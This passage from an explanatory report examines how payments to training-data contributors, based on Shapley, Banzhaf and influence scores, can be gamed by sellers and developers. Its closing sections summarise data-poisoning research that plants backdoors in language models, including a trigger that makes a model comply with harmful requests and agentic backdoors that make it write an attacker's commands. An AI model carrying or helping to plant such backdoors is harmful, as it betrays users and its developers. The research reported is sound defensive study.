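Here S can be any group of the other contributors, and every group has equal weight. The Shapley value instead gives every group size the same total weight, so it puts much more weight than equal weighting does on very small groups, where a copy is most likely to look useful.

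If a contributor adds one copy of their data, each version adds something only to the half of possible groups that don't already contain the other. Each version therefore earns half of the original payment, and the total stays the same. With three versions, each adds something only to the quarter of groups that contain neither of the others, so the total falls to three-quarters of the original.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with a contributor whose data adds 3 on its own, 2 on average when one other contributor has joined, and 1 when both others have. Their formulas give these payments:

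| Copies added | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

Slightly altering the copies to hide them helps very little. If each altered version adds at most ε to the value of any group that already has another version, altering the original and k copies raises the contributor's income by at most (k + 1) × ε.

Banzhaf values also discourage splits when every part is essential. If A and B are worth 1 together and A uses two names, each of the three names, including B's, receives 1/4, so A's total stays at 1/2. If A uses three names, its total falls to 3/8.

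The drawback is that Banzhaf values don't add up to the available money. After A splits into two names, the three payments total only 3/4 of the pool. Ten essential contributors would together receive about 2% of it. The total can also exceed the pool. If any two of three contributors could produce the full value, each would be due half the pool, and the developer would owe 1.5 times the available money.

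The developer could rescale the payments to match the pool, but that can make false names profitable again. Scaling up three payments of 1/4 gives 1/3 each, and A again collects 2/3. If the developer uses the raw values instead, A's second name earns A nothing extra but cuts B's payment from 1/2 to 1/4. As in Agarwal's market, a contributor could use false names to hurt a competitor.

### Paying for clusters instead of names

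Burnat and Davidson's solution groups similar items before calculating payments. They call the results quotient semivalues. A semivalue is a payment rule, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, based on a weighted average of added values, and "quotient" refers to the grouping.

The developer first compares the submitted items and links any two that appear to be the same material. The evidence could be identical files, a shared source record, or a similarity score above a chosen threshold. All items connected by a chain of links form one cluster, even if the first and last items aren't very similar.

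The developer then replaces each cluster with a standard version, for example by keeping only one of several identical files. Otherwise, ten copies of an article would carry ten times the weight in training, which could change the payments. The developer also needs to train the finished model on the standard versions, because copies in the original submissions can distort it even when the payments are correct.

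Next, the developer calculates a Shapley value for each cluster. In the news agency example, there would be two clusters, the news and the court records. The news would earn 750 and the court records 250, however many times B registered the stories.

Finally, the developer divides each cluster's payment among the names that supplied its items. This step can undo the benefits of the earlier ones. If every name gets an equal share of the 750 payment, A and B initially receive 375 each. When B adds a second name, it receives two-thirds of the payment, or 500. Its manipulation gain is 1.33, slightly more than the 1.29 it would get under the ordinary Shapley rule.

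Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide the money according to the number of distinct items owned under each name. This requires a fixed rule for deciding who owns an item submitted under several names. If the developer credited the earliest publisher, A would receive the full 750 and B nothing, but the developer would need publication dates it could trust.

Cheating provably earns a contributor nothing if it leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if the contributor's names together receive the same share of each cluster as a single name would. Otherwise, the possible gain depends on how far the method departs from these conditions and on errors in estimating the values.

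### How well clustering worked in tests

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on a simple classification task with eight contributors, each of whom had 60 examples. One contributor cheated, either by dividing its data cleanly among three names or by submitting copies under extra names. These are the average manipulation gains over 50 runs:

| Payment rule | Clean split | Copies under extra names |
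|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per name | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal payment per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley per cluster, using similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley per cluster, with true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clustering by similarity removed the profit from copying, and slightly altered copies did no better than exact ones. Clustering had no effect on clean splits, because the three names shared no examples that could link them. Records of where each example came from didn't help either, since they only connect copies of the same example. A developer would need other evidence that the names belong to the same contributor, such as shared account details.

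The clean split earned less than the 2.4 that the formula predicts for eight essential contributors. The contributors in this test had partly interchangeable data, so the formula is more useful as a warning about extreme cases than as a forecast.

Lee and colleagues' rule could remove the gain from splitting data among false identities, because it pays the same total for a fixed set of items no matter how many names supply them. Burnat and Davidson suggest clustering the copies first, then adding up the values of each owner's clusters. They give no test results for this combination, and it still needs a fair way to divide clusters that contain several owners' data.

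### When clustering makes cheating more profitable

Burnat and Davidson also tested the effect of errors in the links. In this test, altered copies had a manipulation gain of 1.71 without clustering. The gain was only 1.13 when the method missed 40% of the correct links, but it rose to 2.46 when the method wrongly linked 40% of the unrelated pairs from different contributors. Even with 20% false links, the gain was 1.89, so the developer would have done better without clustering.

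These results come from dividing each cluster's payment equally among names. A false link puts the cheat's names in the same cluster as an honest contributor, so a cheat with three names collects three shares of money that the honest contributor's data helped to earn. In another set of runs with 20% false links, dividing by the number of distinct items reduced the gain from 1.80 with equal shares to 1.38.

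The errors in these tests were random. In practice, a similarity measure would probably make many of its mistakes about the same contributors, such as news agencies that cover the same events.

The right similarity threshold also depends on the type of data. Burnat and Davidson repeated the test with photos and news articles, using neural networks to turn each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. They made altered copies by adding a little random noise to these numbers. For photos, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from cheating. For articles, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 removed it, but at 0.95 and above the gain was 1.78.

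The difference arises mainly because the photo embedding vectors were about 28 times as long as the text ones, so the same noise barely changed their direction. An altered photo still had a similarity of about 0.9998 to the original, while many altered articles scored only about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 missed them. Photos were instead prone to false matches, because honest contributors' pictures of the same kind of object looked alike. At thresholds below about 0.88, chains of links began to join unrelated contributors.

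Burnat and Davidson developed a way to estimate a safe range of thresholds from the embeddings before using the method. They predicted that thresholds of 0.78 and above would work for a second photo collection. The test results matched this prediction, with a gain of 1.00 at 0.80 and above, 1.70 at 0.75 and 2.00 at 0.65.

This supports their method for choosing a threshold, but it is little evidence that clustering helps, since cheating had earned nothing in this collection under the ordinary Shapley rule. In the first photo collection, the gain without clustering was only 1.07. The main evidence for clustering is therefore the text results, where it reduced a gain of 1.72 to 1.00. But the copies in that test were noisy embeddings, and a real cheat would paraphrase the articles, which could change the embeddings much more.

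The tests were also very small. One run with eight contributors, each supplying 100 articles, took 2 hours and 19 minutes, and the equivalent run with photos hadn't finished after four hours. Clustering saves computing time when it merges many items, but if most of the data is original, the developer has to value almost as many clusters as items.

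## Can data be altered so that it scores as more influential?

A contributor can also raise an attribution score by making small changes to the data itself, without adding names or copies. A photo with slightly altered pixels still looks normal to a person, but it may be rated much more important to the model.

Wang and colleagues studied this kind of cheating in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*. They considered a developer that buys a batch of data, trains a model on it, later buys more, retrains on everything and pays for influence on the new model. A dishonest seller can study the old model between rounds. Because most of the training data stays the same, most of what the seller learns still applies to the new model.

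The developer uses top-k compensation: for each item in a private test set, it pays for the 100 highest-scoring contributions. A cheating contributor can't see the other contributors' data, the test set, the model's parameters or the scores. They also have to start with real data and change it only slightly, because the developer would probably notice data that looked artificial.

### Why surprising data scores well

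An influence score depends partly on the gradient of the training item. If the model already predicts an item well, the gradient is small, and giving the item more weight would hardly change the model. An item that the model predicts poorly has a large gradient and can get a much higher score.

TRAK has a similar bias because its score includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct answer. If a small alteration to a photo lowers p from 0.99 to 0.80, this factor rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.20. The rest of the score also changes, so the payment won't necessarily rise in proportion.

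Paying more for surprising data often makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of sparrow photos learns more from its first kingfisher than from another sparrow. But an altered photo of a sparrow can also surprise the model, and the score doesn't show whether the surprise comes from a new subject or from the alteration.

A large gradient can also make a score strongly negative. Mislabelled photos, for example, are surprising but tend to harm the model, so Wang and colleagues left all the labels correct. Under top-k compensation, a contributor whose item scores negative loses only the payment for that item. A cheat can therefore submit many surprising items and be paid for those that happen to score high.

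### The Shadow Attack and the Outlier Attack

A cheat can use the Shadow Attack if they know what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains its model. They train imitation models on similar data, then adjust items until those items score as more influential on the imitation models. Wang and colleagues used 50 imitation models and a simple attribution method to do this, and the altered items still scored higher under the more advanced methods that the developer used.

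The Outlier Attack requires only access to the current model's predictions. The cheat makes small changes to real items so that the model becomes less confident about the correct answers, then sells the altered items as training data. Security researchers have long used such items, called adversarial examples, to make finished models fail.

The cheat's altered items might lose their high scores once the new model trains on them, because its prediction error on them could fall. Wang and colleagues proved that, for influence functions, retraining changes the scores only by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. Their proof applies to simple models for which training has a single best solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

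In most of the image tests, the developer had 10,000 old images and bought 1,000 new ones, including 100 from the cheat, or about 1% of the total. The cheat supplied about 3% of the data in the test with the smallest image collection, and 20 of the 6,274 passages in the text test. The table shows the manipulation gains.

| Model and training data | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
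|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits | Shapley | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, photos of animals and vehicles | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | TRAK | – | 2.6 |

With a different type of imitation model, the Shadow Attack's gain on ResNet-18 fell slightly, to 2.1.

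The paper's abstract says that the Shadow Attack can inflate payments "by at least 200%", which here means to at least double the honest payment, because the paper divides the payment after cheating by the honest one. In the test with the highest figure, 643%, the cheat received 6.4 times the honest amount, and its share of the money rose from 0.98% to 6.31%.

To test whether the design of the alterations mattered, Wang and colleagues also made random changes of the same size to the images. These had almost no effect in the two tests on digit images where they tried them. But on ResNet-18, random changes raised the cheat's share from 0.95% to 1.25%, a factor of 1.3. The Outlier Attack raised it by a factor of only 1.9, so some of that increase may have had little to do with the attack's design.

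Several simple countermeasures failed. When the developer paid only for influence on correct predictions, cheats still gained between 2.1 and 8.4 times the honest payment. When it added randomly cropped and distorted copies of the images to its training data, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 8.2 times that payment. Changing the attribution method didn't stop either attack.

The attacks also worked on a larger collection of 60,000 images, 100 of which came from the cheat. The Outlier Attack multiplied the cheat's share of the money by 6.2, and the Shadow Attack multiplied it by 20. But the cheat's honest share was only 0.09%, which makes very large gains easier to achieve, and even the Shadow Attack raised it to just 1.8%.

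The image alterations were barely visible, but the text alterations were much cruder. The attack replaced 15 characters in each passage, and the model could process only 64 characters at a time. A spell-checker might have caught many of these changes.

### Other scores and kinds of data

Memorisation scores have a similar weakness. They measure how much more often a model gets an item right when that item is in its training data. If models trained with a photo label it correctly 95% of the time and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, its score is 0.65. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) raised images' scores by altering them. A seller could use their most effective method without knowing exactly how the data would be scored or what the other data looked like.

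They also found that, roughly, if a model is very accurate, a seller can always construct items that would get a high memorisation score, unless the training method strictly limits how much any one item can affect the model. Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, provides such a limit. But it would also reduce the measurable influence of honest contributors' data, and that influence is what the developer wants to pay for.

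Another option is to inspect suspicious items before paying for them. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates how far an attribution score could move if the training data changed. It also gives a theoretical justification for using self-influence to find anomalies. Self-influence is the effect of a training item on the model's prediction for that same item. But memorisation is a form of self-influence, and models often memorise rare but genuine items, so a strict filter could reject some of the most valuable genuine data.

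Manipulating the scores of music data may not require optimisation software. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution*, a student project presented in April 2026, used chords, motifs and arpeggios to change the scores of training pieces for models that write music as sequences of notes. Jiaqi Ma, who helped develop the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, advised the project. The abstract describes the method as effective but gives no measurements, so the project is only early evidence that musical knowledge could be enough.

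### Raising a score in shared training

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, as hospitals might do to protect patient records. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. The server can pay participants according to how much their changes improve the model, but it can't inspect the data for alterations.

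Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, tested how one of ten participants could exploit a version of the Shapley value for federated learning. This scoring method rewards participants who fill gaps in the categories their data covers. Each participant had about 3,000 images from only some of the categories. The cheating participant added a small number of computer-generated images from categories it lacked, and tuned them so that its changes would push the model in roughly the direction the model was already moving.

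In the main tests, the participant that cheated was the one that ranked last when everyone was honest. The table shows its rank after cheating and the shared model's accuracy.

| Images | Model | Cheat's new rank | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | ResNet-18 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | WRN-28-10 | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | VGG16 | 4 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
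| Clothing | ResNet-18 | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Clothing | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| Clothing | VGG16 | 5 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| House numbers | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| House numbers | VGG16 | 6 | 83.5% | 81.1% |

The cheat rose in the ranking in all nine tests but reached the top five in only three. Gao and colleagues describe it as moving into the upper half of the ranking, which suggests a larger rise than the tests show.

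The plain-language summary of *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* says that accuracy stayed "nearly unchanged". It fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, but individual results range from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 7.1. The tables don't show how much accuracy varies between identical runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these changes the cheat caused.

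Where accuracy rose, the generated images may have helped the model, so it is debatable whether the participant cheated. But a hospital consortium that wanted to pay for records of real patients would still object to paying for invented ones.

Participants who already ranked near the top had little to gain. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks were less effective in this setting, probably because averaging with other participants' changes diluted them. The Shadow Attack moved the last-placed participant up to sixth and the Outlier Attack to eighth, compared with fourth for the new method. A participant who ranked second without manipulation fell to third with the Shadow Attack and fifth with the Outlier Attack.

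Gao and colleagues tested one defence, which discards changes that look very different from everyone else's. It caught the cheat at most 2% of the time, whereas picking one participant at random in each round would have caught it 10% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the cheat deliberately made its changes look normal. The result is little evidence of how well defences designed to protect attribution scores would work, and the researchers say none yet exist for federated learning.

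### Sabotaging the valuation

In federated learning, participants can also cheat after the final model is finished, because leave-one-out and Shapley values require extra models trained on only some of the data, and the participants have to help train them.

Suppose the finished model scores 90 on a test and one participant supplied two blocks of data. To value the first block, the server asks everyone to retrain without it. If everyone does so honestly, the new model scores 88, so the block is worth 2 points. But if the participant secretly spoils its second block for this retraining, the score might fall to 50, and the first block would appear to be worth 40 points. The participant can inflate the second block's value the same way, by spoiling the first block when the server asks for retraining without the second.

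*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of cheating with three participants and three types of federated learning. The cheating participant's Shapley value rose by 106% to 210%, to between 2.1 and 3.1 times its honest level. These percentages are increases, unlike those of Wang and colleagues. Leave-one-out values rose by as much as 53,265%, partly because the honest values were close to zero. Banzhaf values, which can resist copying, also rose by 81% to 348%.

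Zheng and colleagues proposed a payment rule, Truth-Shapley, that values each participant using only models trained on all of its data or none of it. The participant's total payment therefore doesn't depend on models trained on only part of its data. Spoiling the data when all of it is in use would only make the participant look less valuable.

The attack gained nothing against Truth-Shapley in the tests, but this follows from the rule's design, which leaves participants no partial datasets to misreport. Truth-Shapley's guarantee also holds only if participants believe that their honest data makes the model as good as possible. A participant that held back better data during the original training could still use it in the valuation to look more valuable.

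Truth-Shapley also conflicts with Lee and colleagues' rule against shell companies. That rule values every item separately, which leaves it open to data overvaluation. Because Truth-Shapley values whole owners, an owner could again profit by splitting data between companies. A developer that holds all the data can avoid this conflict by doing the retraining itself.

### When the payer changes the scores

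Contributors also have reason to worry about whoever calculates the scores. A developer that pays for data from a fixed pool can save money by raising the scores of its own data or free material, if these count towards the pool. If the whole pool goes to outside contributors, the developer saves nothing by changing their shares, but it could still favour one of them in return for a secret payment. An attribution company can have a similar conflict of interest if its owner supplies training data. This could apply to Sureel, which Warner Music Group owns.

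*Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that whoever trains a model can raise the influence scores of chosen training items without changing the data or the scoring formula. Many slightly different versions of a model have almost the same accuracy but differ in which training items are most influential. A dishonest developer can search for a version that gives higher scores to the items it wants to promote.

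A 2024 version of *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* reports a test of this on 50 randomly chosen images from each of three collections. The researchers could move 64%, 88% and 74% of the images to first place, one at a time, with at most a 3-point loss in accuracy. They also proved that some items can't reach first place in any version of the model. These results are all for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, although it used image features from a larger network.

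A developer could also invent the scores, but this would be easier to detect. Genuine influence scores follow a strict mathematical pattern, which an auditor could check by requesting scores for various test items. Manipulated models produce genuine scores, so they would pass this check. Yadav and colleagues suggest two other defences. The developer could provide a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly, or an auditor could check whether the model's parameters minimise the training error.

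The newest test applies this idea to a language model. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg. In each run, they treated 15 of the books as works whose authors would be paid and the other five as free. They then trained the model further on the paid books and, in some versions, also made it worse at predicting the free ones, a process called unlearning.

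This method uses the same bias as the Outlier Attack. Further training makes the paid books less surprising to the model, which lowers their scores, while unlearning makes the free books more surprising. The table shows how much of each dollar went to the authors.

| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Correct predictions on paid books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
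| On paid books only | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% |
| With weak unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% |
| With stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% |

The strongest version cut the authors' income by 62.5% under TRAK but only 16.7% under LoGra. Some authors lost much more, up to 89% under TRAK. In a separate demonstration, the payment to George Lucas for text in the style of *Star Wars* fell from $0.45 to $0.10.

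Keating and colleagues argue that the developer keeps the value of the authors' work while paying less for it. Their evidence is mixed. They used another AI model, GPT-4o, to identify which of the 20 books each generated passage resembled. It chose the right one 82% of the time after the strongest manipulation, up from 67%. But the model that generated the passages also became much worse at predicting the next character in the authors' books. A model that overuses a book's typical names and phrases might make its passages easier for GPT-4o to match while writing worse text. Few developers would accept such a large loss of accuracy to reduce royalties.

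The smaller effects may matter more in practice. Further training on only the paid books reduced the authors' income by 9% under TRAK and 7% under LoGra. Developers do this kind of training for ordinary reasons, so authors could lose money even if the developer did not intend to cheat them.

A developer can also affect payments by choosing how influence is measured. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that most individuals' Shapley-based payments depended heavily on which measure of model performance the evaluator used, and that this choice could favour one demographic group over another. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that adding noise to the test data pushed Shapley values towards zero. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith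 could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. A contract could reduce these risks by fixing the method, the performance measure and the test data in advance.

### Would this work on large models?

Nobody seems to have tested payment manipulation on a language or music model of commercial size. Keating and colleagues used a model with about 11 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than many commercial models have, and plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion.

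Some of the attacks would be much harder to carry out on a large language model. A Shadow Attack would require training dozens of imitations of the model, which few contributors could afford. The Outlier Attack is cheaper, but a cheat needs to measure how confident the model is, and many commercial services don't show this. The cheat would also have to get the altered data past the developer's quality filters and wait for the next round of training to find out whether it worked. A dishonest developer has none of these problems because it controls the model.

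Attribution is also less reliable for large language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. It also describes an earlier attack that used influence functions to choose and alter training data to change a model's behaviour. The attack worked reliably on image models, but on language models its effects faded with longer training. A cheat who tests altered data against similar estimates before submitting it might therefore see little of the expected gain.

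The scores do contain some information, however. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added biased instructions about Joe Biden to a language model's training data, which made its answers about him more negative. A good attribution method should rank these instructions near the top. The paper's new method placed more than 60% of them in the top-scoring 20% of items, and an existing method, LESS, placed 44% there. Both did clearly better than the 20% expected from random ranking, but payments based on their scores would still have been too low for many of the items that had changed the model.

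There is also reason to expect the basic weakness to persist in larger models. According to Keating and colleagues, the paper that introduced LoGra noted that a few unusual passages with very large gradients can dominate influence scores. It found the problem especially severe for language models, because a passage's gradient is the sum of its words' gradients. So cheats may have less control over their scores in a large model, but unusual text could still earn too much.

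Noise also makes cheating harder to prove. An author whose income fell by 17%, as happened under LoGra in the strongest test, would struggle to tell whether the cause was the developer's extra training, a competitor's altered data or random variation.

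## When does gaming the payment poison the model?

Cheating can damage the model when it changes the training data, which faking use does not do. Contributors paid by volume may fill the dataset with copies and machine-made filler, which can unintentionally make the model worse. Contributors who alter items to raise their scores use some of the same techniques as people who sabotage models. Someone who wants to sabotage a model can also use a payment scheme to get data into it, and may even earn royalties.

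### A marketplace full of AI images

Photographers and illustrators sell licences to their images on Adobe Stock. Adobe also trains its image generator, Firefly, on this library and has paid contributors an annual bonus since 2023. According to Adobe (2023), the first bonus depended on how many approved images a contributor had ever submitted and how many licences to those images had sold in the past year, with more weight on the licences.

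Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that some of Adobe's early bonuses went to people who had submitted AI-generated images. Adobe included AI-generated content again for the September 2026 bonus. Adobe also lets contributors sell images they made with Firefly, so in principle they could earn a bonus for training Firefly on its own output.

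Adobe Stock has filled quickly with AI images. In May 2023 it held 8.5 million, or 2.5% of the total, by the photo producer Robert Kneschke's count. By April 2025 it held 313 million, alongside 342 million other images, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Adobe disputes the percentage. Jill_C (2025), a volunteer on Adobe's support forum, later counted nearly 400 million AI items out of 839 million, also just under half. Jill_C also reported that buyers were complaining about the many poor and nearly identical images. In May 2025 Adobe (2025) introduced weekly limits on submissions.

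The training bonus probably didn't cause much of this. It comes once a year at Adobe's discretion, while contributors can sell licences all the time. But it adds to the reward for uploading more, and Adobe evidently expects some people to cheat for it, because it warns that contributors who inflate their licence downloads may lose the bonus and their account.

AI-generated images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data in April 2024, according to *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*, The Decoder's summary of a Bloomberg report. Most of the AI images on Adobe Stock arrived after that. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how AI images affected Firefly, so the best evidence of harm comes from experiments with text.

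### What copies and filler do to a model

Copies can do more harm than taking up space. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that was 90% new and 10% repeated documents. They kept that split fixed and varied how often each document was repeated, from many documents repeated a few times to a few repeated thousands of times.

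The damage was greatest between these extremes. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 4.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), or a few dozen novels' worth of text, repeated roughly 155 times. The model predicted new text no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. If the copies had only been useless, the effective loss of computing power should have been closer to 10%, the share of training spent on them.

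In the worst case, a model one-tenth the size lost only 19% of its computing power, so the problem grew with size in these tests. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on a curve fitted to six training runs. Developers usually remove exact copies before training, so a cheat would have to disguise them. The experiment didn't test disguised copies.

Machine-written text can be repetitive even if nobody copies it. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a collection of AI-written clinical text that was 79% redundant. The researchers trained one model on this collection and another on an equal amount of text without the redundancy, then tested both on a standard set of disease names. The second model scored 0.029 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a small but consistent improvement. For rare diseases, the improvement was too small to distinguish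 from chance.

Paying for popularity could make data worse without any cheating, if contributors start writing whatever gets the most attention. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how such material affects a model, using posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways. The first was very short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, which they compared with long posts that had none. For the second, an AI model sorted posts by content and labelled material such as clickbait and conspiracy theories as junk.

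They then trained several language models further on different mixtures. The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored on difficult science questions when it wrote out its reasoning. It scored 77.2 before this training.

| Share of junk | Junk defined by popularity and length | Junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 |

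A 20% share of junk made hardly any difference, so a few contributors who chase popularity probably wouldn't do much harm. The effect became serious only when junk made up most of the mixture. Even the long, unpopular posts lowered the score by about five points, so some of the decline came from training on tweets of any kind.

The result is still a problem for pay-per-use schemes because they count something close to popularity. Xing and colleagues found that a post's popularity predicted the harm better than its length did. Further training on clean data repaired only part of the damage.

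Filler does at least lower test scores, so a developer has a chance of noticing it. Deliberate poisoning can be much harder to see.

### Altering data for money or for sabotage

Attackers used influence functions long before anyone proposed royalties based on them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes research from 2017 and 2018 that used these estimates to design harmful training items, and also to correct mislabelled ones. Both attackers and cheats look for a change to item i that raises its influence, I(i, y), but they care about different outputs:

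attacker: raise I(i, y) for one chosen output y

cheat: raise Σ I(i, y) over all the outputs that earn money

A cheat usually has no reason to damage the model, because a worse product brings in less money to share. Gao and colleagues define their attack on shared training so that the model's accuracy must stay within a small tolerance. The Outlier Attack leaves the labels correct on the items it alters, and security researchers sometimes deliberately train models on such items to make them more robust. Cheating for influence may therefore do less harm than its resemblance to sabotage suggests. But a developer who discovers hidden alterations can't easily tell whether they came from a cheat or a saboteur, since a careful saboteur also keeps the model's accuracy normal.

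Some artists alter their images with Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024. They want to stop developers from training on their work without permission, not to earn money from the altered images. People barely notice the changes, but they can teach an image generator false associations, such as confusing dogs with cats. A cheat could still bring these images into a payment scheme by copying them from the web and registering them as original work.

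### How little data an attacker needs

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, for roughly $60. That is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Under a pay-per-use scheme, the developer might instead pay the attacker for the poisoned images.

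In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents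 into the training data.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. To reach 0.1%, an attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found a similar pattern for two other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and another made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones the attack needed.

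These results have limits. Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Even so, 250 documents would be easy to hide in an ordinary contributor's submission. The attacker would use the scheme to get them into the training data. The income would hardly matter, since 250 pages would earn 25 cents at Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001 a page. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors who supply fine-tuning examples as a possible route, although they say researchers have studied its practicality less than that of poisoning the web.

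### What researchers have found since

An attacker who plants text on the open web loses most of it before training begins. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if someone posted it in website comments. They simulated this on stored copies of web pages. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments, standard software kept 71.9% of the comments when it extracted the text, and quality filters kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

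0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages. A contributor whose documents the developer has agreed to buy avoids the first two losses and would need only about 4,500 documents, even if the developer's filters were equally strict.

Graf and colleagues also found that such text could make small models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, but later training on clean instructions removed most of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models more than ten times as large kept less than 15%.

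A more dangerous backdoor was stronger in larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer by writing commands. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the initial training text, and all later training was clean. When a request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

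Perhaps the results differ because a preference for Boeing affects ordinary answers, so ordinary training can change it. A backdoor with a rare trigger has no effect during clean training, which may leave it largely intact.

However, this attack needed far more than 250 documents. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. They also tested a different trigger, which worked on 20% of requests with the full amount but on only 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 documents. The 250-document result may therefore apply only to simple behaviours. A supplier of half a million documents would be conspicuous in a small scheme but perhaps not in a very large one. Adobe Stock, for example, was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025, according to Kneschke.

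### Would accurate valuation deter poisoning?

Payment by influence might seem to protect the developer, because data that makes the model worse should earn less. In one benchmark it did. Burnat and Davidson had one of eight contributors supply some examples with wrong labels, and compared that contributor's payment with what honest data would have earned:

| Payment rule | Payment relative to honest data |
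|---|---|
| Equal payment per name | 0.98 |
| Equal payment per example | 0.98 |
| Shapley | 0.57 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.26 |

The leave-one-out result varied so much between runs that it could easily have been positive. The Shapley result varied much less. Under the Shapley rule, a contributor who mislabels data loses 43% of the payment, whereas under equal payments the contributor loses almost nothing. Clustering similar items made no difference, since it only detects copies.

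A 43% cut might not be enough to deter careless suppliers. Suppose honest data earns 100 and careful labelling costs 50. An honest supplier would make a profit of 50, but one who skipped the labelling would make 57 after the cut.

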